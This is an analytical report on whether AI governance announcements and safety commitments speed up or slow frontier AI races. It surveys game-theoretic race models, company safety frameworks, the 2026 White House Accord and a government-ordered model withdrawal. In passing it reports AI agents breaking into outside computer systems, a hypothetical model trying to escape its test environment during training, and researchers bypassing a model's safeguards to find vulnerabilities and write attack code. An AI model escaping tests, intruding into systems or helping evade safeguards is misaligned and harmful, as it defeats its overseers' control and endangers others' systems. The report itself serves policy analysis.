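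To test whether governments respond to a rival's speech about AI, researchers could look at budget decisions that followed such a speech in months without a new model or restriction. Internal documents that cite the speech would be better evidence.

People can also change how they talk about a rival. In 2023, Dario Amodei told the US Senate that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026, he instead proposed a plan that aimed for an eventual agreement with authoritarian states.

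### The case for meetings between rivals

If governments speed up AI because they fear each other, a pledge by American companies will not remove that fear. An agreement between governments might, and they can't reach one without meeting. A summit that attracts some extra investment could therefore still slow the race if it led both sides to show restraint. Presidents Biden and Xi set a small precedent when they agreed on limiting AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials held talks on AI in Geneva. But that agreement didn't require either country to give up commercial progress, so it is weak evidence that they would accept limits on frontier models.

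The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, open to all 193 member states. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments evidently worried more about missing out on AI than about how fast it was developing. The United States sent a White House adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth. The dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

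China has been building its own organisation. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai later that July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in the city. The conference was also a trade fair, with more than 300 product launches planned. The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. At its summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting AI-driven growth. Meetings like these can increase competition between the two blocs, because each side uses them to win partners and markets.

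Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is meant to include both. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced it on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, where Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will pursue the Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

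Disclosure and independent checks could help with the security dilemma, since a government that knows what a rival is building has less reason to assume the worst. But the proposal doesn't limit the speed of development, and because the G20 works by consensus, either the United States or China could weaken the proposal. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. If other governments also wait, talks on common rules could delay national laws.

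The Compact would be a common rule only if it set such a limit for both American and Chinese developers. Whether they kept to it would depend on how easily each side could detect the other's cheating and how much it could gain by cheating itself.

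## What models of an AI race predict

Whether a developer or state keeps to a limit on AI depends on what it could gain by breaking the limit and what it expects others to do. Economists and philosophers study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, for example when every developer neglects safety because its rivals do.

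In these models, a governance announcement affects the race only if it changes one of the inputs, such as the value of winning, the danger of losing control of AI, or what competitors know about each other. The models can therefore show which kinds of announcement might speed up or slow down a race, but not how much real announcements have done so.

### Why more rivals and more knowledge can raise the danger

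Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses its safety effort, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

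Suppose no team knows any capabilities, not even its own. If a team cuts its safety effort by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and then the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

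If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60% of the time. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

Knowing more makes the teams less careful. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the same values of μ and e.

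| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When all capabilities are public and e = 1, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, because a rival that takes none would otherwise overtake it. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% risk of disaster. The leader would have taken more care if it had not known that the race was close.

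Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

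This model gives a reason to hold summits if they build trust between developers. Halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Publishing how far each developer has got, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss curves in late 2026, could do harm. But teams in the model choose their safety effort only once, so none can respond to what another does. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. A team that feared extinction more than defeat would be more careful.

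### Punishing risk-taking, or only broken promises

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when an AI race needs regulation. In its model, two developers must complete a number of steps to win a large prize. A safe developer takes precautions that reduce its payoff at every step, and it moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, v, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

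When the prize is large and close, the cost of safety matters little compared with the speed gained by skipping it. Two developers that skip safety finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses its half of the prize with probability p. They are better off than two safe developers if v × (1 − p) > 1, or equivalently if p < 1 − 1/v.

An individual developer has a stronger reason to be unsafe. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, or three times as much in total, and it does so v times as fast. Unsafe development therefore spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3v). For a speed of 1.5, this gives three zones:

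| Disaster risk | Better for both developers | What they choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 33% | unsafe | unsafe |
| 33–78% | safe | unsafe |
| above 78% | safe | safe |

Regulation would help only in the middle zone. That zone grows when more developers take part, because the chance that at least one of them is unsafe rises. If the prize is far away, the income earned along the way matters more than winning, and most developers choose safety. When the risk is low, they can even be more cautious than is in their own interest.

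A regulator could punish all unsafe development by slowing down those responsible. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, show that when such punishment is effective and easy to impose, it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where taking risks would benefit both developers. To punish only in the middle zone, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance. The risk of a new technology often can't be known until many people use it, and by then the technology is hard to control.

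Their alternative is a voluntary commitment to act safely, which two developers can make before the race. A developer that signs and then cheats faces a sanction, but one that refuses to sign can take risks openly without a sanction. In the low-risk zone, the open risk-takers do best, so useful innovation continues. In much of the middle zone, the best strategy is to sign, act safely towards other signatories, and punish those that cheat. Developers using this strategy drop all precautions against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing gives no head start.

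In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) finds that sanctions on all risk-taking make the middle zone safer but block innovation in the low-risk zone, while sanctions on broken commitments make the middle zone much safer without blocking that innovation. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution punishes the developer that breaks its commitment. If sanctions are weak, developers that sign pledges and break them can survive. The results are therefore evidence for pledges backed by penalties, and the White House Accord has no penalties.

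The low-risk zone still includes a 30% chance of disaster at a speed of 1.5, because the model counts only developers' gains and losses. Sharing the damage among the developers does not change the boundaries for a short race, but the model leaves out harm to the public. It therefore suits a faulty product better than a loss of control over AI. It also assumes that developers can learn by watching who does well in many races, whereas a race to superhuman AI might happen only once.

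### How fast competing developers choose to go

Gan's model of how developers catch up after slowing down also covers the competition between them. A catastrophe in this model ruins every developer. Three frontier developers each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research in the period before AI outperforms top human experts. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Each developer tries to maximise:

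payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−r × T) × (Π × p + B)

H is the total hazard that all three create, and e^(−H) is the probability that no catastrophe happens. T is the month in which the developer reaches the end of the period, and r is the monthly rate at which it discounts later profits. B is what its business is worth without the prize, Π is the value of commercial leadership, and p is its chance of winning that leadership. For developer i of N:

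p(i) = e^(−κ × T(i)) ÷ [e^(−κ × T(1)) + … + e^(−κ × T(N))]

The number κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets it to 7.5% a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

A month's delay reduces the hazard because safety research continues in the meantime and makes later models less dangerous. A single developer, however, avoids only the hazard from its own models, which is one third of the industry's. It also gets its profits later and becomes less likely to win the prize. Developers stop speeding up at the point where the hazard that a month's delay would save equals:

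N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, Π ÷ (Π + N × B). With three developers, r = 0.25% a month and π = 0.5, the threshold is:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, or about 8.3% a month

Under a common rule, everyone slows down together. Nobody's chance of winning changes, and the rule takes account of the whole hazard, so the threshold is r, or 0.25% a month. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require. The table shows the resulting speeds and risks.

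| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
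| Four racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop. Governments would be unlikely to accept that while foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, kept going. The case with at most 12 months of delay is more realistic, and it lowers the risk by 28 percentage points instead of 69.

Developers move fast both because they compete for the prize and because they ignore most of the hazard they create for others. If Gan removes competition from the model first, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes developers take account of all the hazard they cause, competition explains only 39% of the difference. The percentages differ because each problem makes the other worse, so neither is the true share.

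### An announcement that makes the prize look bigger

Suppose an announcement convinces developers that leadership in AI is worth more than they thought, and π rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This is an illustration added here, not one of Gan's results. The threshold becomes:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.6 = 9.75%, or about 9.8% a month

Developers would therefore race faster. In Gan's other results, developers with a threshold of about 8.9% put 75% of their computing power into capability research, and the most they can put in is 95%. At a threshold of 9.75%, they would put in between 75% and 95%. The period would shrink from 18 months to between 14.6 and 15.8 months, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from 75% to between 79% and 81%.

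To raise π this much, the announcement would have to make the prize look 50% more valuable. A summit declaration is unlikely to do that. A credible claim by a leading developer that superhuman AI is a year away might, but it could also make AI look more dangerous. If developers came to believe the hazard was 18% higher at every stage, that would cancel the effect of the larger prize, and they would stay at 50%. The advertising effect of a warning depends on how much it changes beliefs about the prize compared with beliefs about the danger.

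Shrinking the prize has a larger effect in the opposite direction. When Gan lowers π to 0.25, which requires a prize only a third as large, research falls to 8.4% of computing power and the risk falls to 49%. A government might shrink the prize that much by making the winner share its gains.

### Safer development can be faster development

In Gan's model, forcing every developer to put more computing power into safety research leads to risk compensation. Each month of racing then adds less danger, but the prize is just as valuable, so developers speed up.

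| Computing power for safety research | Computing power for capability research | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the last row, capability and safety research together use all the computing power, leaving none for customers, and the developers would go still faster if they could.

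Safety research still does more good than harm in Gan's model. If it became 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Developers instead raise their research share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the cases he tests with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Opposing safety measures because they encourage racing would require evidence of a much stronger racing response.

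### When one developer slows down alone

In Gan's main case, when one developer slows down unilaterally, its rivals slow down a little too, whereas opponents of such a slowdown often fear that rivals will speed up and take the lead. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. With one fewer serious competitor, each already has a better chance of winning and gains less from extra speed. If the prize were small compared with the rest of the business, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

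The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve as a common rule, applied to all three developers. A developer that adopts a milder limit of 10% research achieves 30% of the gain from a common rule at that level. One developer out of three therefore delivers slightly less than a third of the benefit, and it gives up most of its chance of winning.

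A voluntary promise by all three to keep to 0.06% would not last in this model. Each would gain by speeding up again, because the hazard it would avoid by waiting is far below its racing threshold.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord. The Accord covers safety controls and audits, but each developer can still choose its own research share. The threshold does not change, so the race is as fast as before. Audits may lead to more or better safety research, but risk compensation would cancel part of the benefit. Making the Accord's safety terms legally binding would not slow the race either, unless the law also limited speed.

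This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the Accord affects only safety work. Regular meetings between the companies could make them less worried about losing to each other, and a presidential ceremony could make leadership in AI look more valuable. Either effect would change π or κ. The model can predict the effects of such a change, but it can't establish whether the Accord caused one.

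### How far to trust Gan's numbers

The 75% risk, like the 18 months, is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research, then chooses κ to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to cause such a race if the other assumptions were right, but it can't confirm that competition is that strong.

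The results are sensitive to how dangerous AI is. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threshold for racing developers is 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, developers would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even if they gained nothing by arriving early. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a risk of 5–10%. Those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff, so they may understate the risk in his scenario. But if developers believe them, competition may not be the main reason they hurry.

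Developers in the model choose one research share and keep it, so they can't respond when a rival speeds up. They earn nothing from customers during the period, although real developers depend on customer revenue to pay for chips. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts.

These predictions also depend on safety research being productive. If developers learned nothing from it, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them. In a companion paper, Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the hazard to about 1% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes, and nobody knows whether it is.

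### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that each state would do better by racing, whatever the others did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument with a model of two states. A state that races is more likely to win, but its AI causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that "pauses" develops AI with maximum safety and can still win.

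A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A mutual pause is stable if each state would rather keep pausing than break away:

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s) ÷ σ)) × q − 1

Here s is the safety of a racing state (0.85), σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q is the chance that the rival wins if both pause. For two equal states (q = 0.5) with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right side is 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The pause is then stable if both states consider a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

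A stricter condition applies if the rival is already racing. The table gives both results for equal states, based on Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to keep a mutual pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If C is below the first threshold, both states race. If C is above the second, each state pauses whatever the other does. If C is between the two, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Each state prefers the mutual pause but will race if it expects the other to. In this range, talks, inspections and public commitments could determine whether the states pause or race.

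A wide lead can make a moratorium harder to agree on, although it makes the leading state more careful. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states raced or both paused. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The follower races even if the leader pauses, because cutting safety is its only realistic chance of winning.

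Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to the 2023 pause letter, the Bletchley Declaration, Biden's executive order and the new safety institutes. These show growing concern in 2023 and 2024. But Trump later revoked the order, and Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter and supports a ban. The model also leaves out how states would check that a rival is pausing.

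States might also overestimate W. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If governments came to believe this, the thresholds would fall and a moratorium would be easier to keep.

### When greater danger does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) comes to almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both sides whoever causes it. A player that waits is just as exposed to its rival's mistakes and also loses the prize. A catastrophe would do a player the same harm whether it races or waits, so that harm cancels out of the decision.

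Tan describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy AI even though they expect to lose from doing so. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and smaller disasters along the way don't stop the race. Making developers liable for the damage or forcing the winner to share the prize could eliminate this region.

The cancellation holds only if a player's own restraint does not make a catastrophe less likely. This may be roughly true for a small developer with many reckless rivals. It is less convincing for the United States and China, or for three leading developers, because if one of them slows down, a large part of the danger is removed.

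### Hidden progress

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g. There is no danger unless a firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, in which case both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the hazard of racing, averaged in a way that gives more weight to the near future:

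- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep up an agreement to stay level with safety knowledge.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both stable. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. Two equal firms earn 16% more by pacing than by racing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5% less than if it had raced too. The leader's decision therefore depends on whether it expects its rival to slow down as well.

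In this middle range, an announcement could slow the race without changing anyone's costs or profits. If one firm publicly offers to slow down and the other believes it, both may move from racing to pacing. The September 2026 calls might have worked this way, since competitors endorsed them within days. But the model shows only that both outcomes are stable, not how firms get from one to the other, and a rival may not believe an offer that a firm loses nothing by making.

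Pacing is harder when progress is hidden. A firm may have a much better model internally than the one it sells, and its rival learns of the better model only when it is released. A firm that breaks the agreement can then build a lead before its rival notices, and that lead lasts even if the rival starts racing in response. At intermediate hazards, firms keep pacing only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. In the example above, with a constant hazard, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the longest delay that still allows pacing by about two-thirds.

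Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators see models before release, which would shorten the time in which a firm could cheat unnoticed. The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could have this effect, provided the evaluators tell competitors enough about what they see. But if the hazard is low, pacing is unstable no matter how open the firms are, because they would rather race.

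### Where the models agree and why they differ

The clearest common result is that a larger gap between winning and losing makes developers less careful or faster. Armstrong and colleagues represent this gap as enmity, Gan as the prize share, and Roussel and colleagues as the winner's advantage. An announcement that presents AI leadership as decisive for national power therefore makes a race more likely, while a credible plan to share the benefits makes it less likely, even if the plan contains no safety rules.

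Adding competitors usually makes matters worse too, but this depends on what they know and how much danger each one adds. Restraint by one competitor generally achieves less than a rule that applies to all of them, and it is in that competitor's own interest only when the danger is very high or rivals are likely to respond.

The models differ on whether danger deters racing because they differ on whether holding back makes a competitor safer. In Tan's model, a competitor that holds back is just as likely to suffer a catastrophe. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, holding back can make everyone safer, so competitors have reason to do so if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

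Transparency is harmful in Armstrong and colleagues because each team chooses once and can use information only to judge how little safety it can get away with. In Fudenberg and Koh it helps, because firms can respond to what they see, which makes cheating less attractive. Real developers can change their plans every month, so the assumption that firms can respond is more realistic. The one-time choice may still fit the final weeks before a decisive breakthrough, when there is no time to respond. Gan models a more extreme form of openness, in which developers immediately publish all their capability findings. Nobody can then get ahead, and developers slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, developers keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use the published ones.

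Better safety research also has different effects in the two models. In Gan's model, developers use part of the improvement to race harder, because each sets its speed without being able to respond to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Firms that pace also advance faster, but only as far as safety knowledge can handle. So whether a safety measure leads to risk compensation may depend on whether developers already have a way to restrain each other.

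Finally, Han and colleagues treat some risk-taking as useful because a disaster in their model hurts only the developers. The other models include a catastrophe that harms every competitor, which makes speed much harder to justify. A government could reasonably use Han's approach for medical software and Gan's for frontier models.

If a single developer delayed, its rivals' response would help show which model is closest to reality. In Gan's main case, rivals slow down slightly. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh, they either delay too or keep racing, depending on what they expect. If rivals speed up, it may be because the prize is small compared with their other business, or because they see the delay as a chance to take the lead. Researchers would need to know the rivals' earlier plans to tell whether they were responding to the delay or doing what they had already decided to do.

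## Whether safety commitments and release controls have slowed developers

A safety measure can delay a model's training, its public release, or its use inside the company that developed it. Outsiders notice release delays most easily, but the pace of AI development depends more on training and, now that AI does a growing share of the research, on internal use.

A fixed review period before release delays each model but doesn't change how often new ones come out. If a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and a government reviews each one for 30 days, the public gets every model 30 days late but still gets a new one every 90 days.

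If the developer also can't use the new model internally during the 30-day review, and its researchers work at two-thirds of their usual speed with the old one, they do 20 days' worth of work in that time. The next model then takes 100 days instead of 90, and so does every model after it. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's promise in November 2026 to keep each new frontier model out of research on better ones for 14 days would add less than five days per model.

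A late release can also slow the next model indirectly, because the developer earns less and learns less from users while it waits.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, and four more companies joined later. A safety framework is a company's plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No outside body could enforce these promises.

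Most leading developers published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to specify a capability level at which they would pause development. Without one, it is hard to tell when a company has broken its promise, and the company can easily continue development.

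Those scores measure documents, and a company with a vague framework might still behave carefully. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) instead scored companies' disclosed behaviour against an earlier set of pledges from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, although companies have good reasons not to publish security details.

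Governments did not check the Seoul promises closely. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the Paris programme included no follow-up on the frameworks due by then. A company that had published a weak framework, or none, faced no public questioning there.

### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes delayed a release for safety reasons. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research and did not release Claude until March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between. Anthropic had no safety framework yet, so the delay came from the founders' judgement.

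In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models to run more safety tests. Anyone can download the models' weights, and OpenAI can't recall them once people have copied them. The models came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. OpenAI tested them against the thresholds in its safety framework, so the framework plausibly contributed to the delay, though the company had already postponed the release once for other reasons.

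Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The public waited two months for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. In the month before that launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This may have slowed other projects, but the company did not say which.

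A framework can also change how a company releases a model without changing the release date. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic had prepared stricter protections in advance, so it was able to activate them and release the model on the same day.

None of these cases shows that a framework stopped a training run. The best candidate is Anthropic's decision on 30 November 2026 to delay training its next models by at least six weeks. Twenty days earlier, the company had said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The order of events suggests a link, but Amodei presented the delay as part of his wider plan for slowing frontier AI development, so he might have chosen it without the policy.

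### Looser frameworks and imitation

In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Kaplan argued that stopping made little sense while competitors continued.

Anthropic gave investors a similar message when it prepared to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company would let evaluators in on its own but would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic needs fast-growing revenue to meet bills of that size, which makes a long pause expensive. The six-week training delay a month later showed that Anthropic would make some sacrifice alone, though a small one compared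 with an open-ended halt.

Other companies had already made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors did. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made its adoption of some measures conditional on whether other developers adopted them too. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

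It is harder to show that these changes sped anyone up. Anthropic's old promise had never visibly stopped a training run, so dropping it may have changed nothing at first. But the promise might have started to matter soon afterwards, because the company's models improved quickly in 2026 and companies have the most reason to drop a promise when it is about to restrict them.

Supporters of safety frameworks say the frameworks raise standards because companies copy each other. The dates partly support this. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments then spread the idea to companies such as Amazon and the Korean internet company Naver. California later passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

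Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that companies copied only some of each other's best practices. A company that adopted the best practice from every existing framework would have scored 52%, while the best actual framework scored 35%. Clauses allowing companies to weaken their safeguards also spread. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, several months before Google DeepMind and OpenAI published similar clauses.

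Companies may still have made releases safer by copying one another's safety practices, which gave them tests to run and protections to prepare. Copying has done less to slow releases, because companies can adopt a competitor's safety test without losing much time but have reason not to pause, since they would fall behind unless everyone else paused too.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken into outside computer systems. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while Microsoft and Amazon did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

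1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the people doing this work.

The Accord does not limit speed or specify any result that would oblige a company to stop training, so Gan's model predicts no change in pace. The Accord could still cause some delays. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the second layer is meant to ensure that "any issues are remediated". If monitoring during training showed that a model was trying to escape its test environment, a conscientious company might halt the run to fix the problem. The company would decide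 how serious the problem was and how long to wait, since the Accord creates no new legal requirements.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also used the meeting to reiterate his support for rapid data centre expansion, although a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month had found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good. Since his position had not changed, investors learned little new about construction. It may have been more useful for them to learn that the most alarming AI incidents so far had led to self-regulation instead of a law.

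Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October welcomed the government's hands-off approach. People at an investment event there said it would raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security. But a venture capital researcher at the event attributed the large flow of money into defence technology to a $1 trillion defence budget, with $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. That budget is a direct reason to invest, and it would exist without the 308-word Accord. An event on defence investment also attracts people who already want to invest.

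Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the news on the day of the signing included OpenAI seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and a leaked Anthropic prospectus setting out a path to more than $2 trillion. Neither company could have prepared these plans in response to an agreement signed that day. In the same day's news, Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety.

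People closer to safety work were less impressed. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that model generations were now only weeks apart. If so, a company could replace a model before an audit that takes a few months is finished.

The Accord had no deadlines until the signatories met Trump's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points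 out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before they have minimum standards to check against. More importantly for the speed of development, no audit deadline depends on when a model is released. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, launch a new model in January and receive the first assessment in the summer.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

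The American government had already shown in June that it could go beyond voluntary requests. Trump's order of 2 June set up the voluntary framework for early government access to new models and expressly did not create a licensing requirement. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

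Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the American and British governments for weeks before the release, and the framework was not final until August. The timing therefore may not reflect a rush to release before the framework took effect.

Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model.

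The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and that several of its own older models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. If that is right, the withdrawal removed little capability from the market, although Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem.

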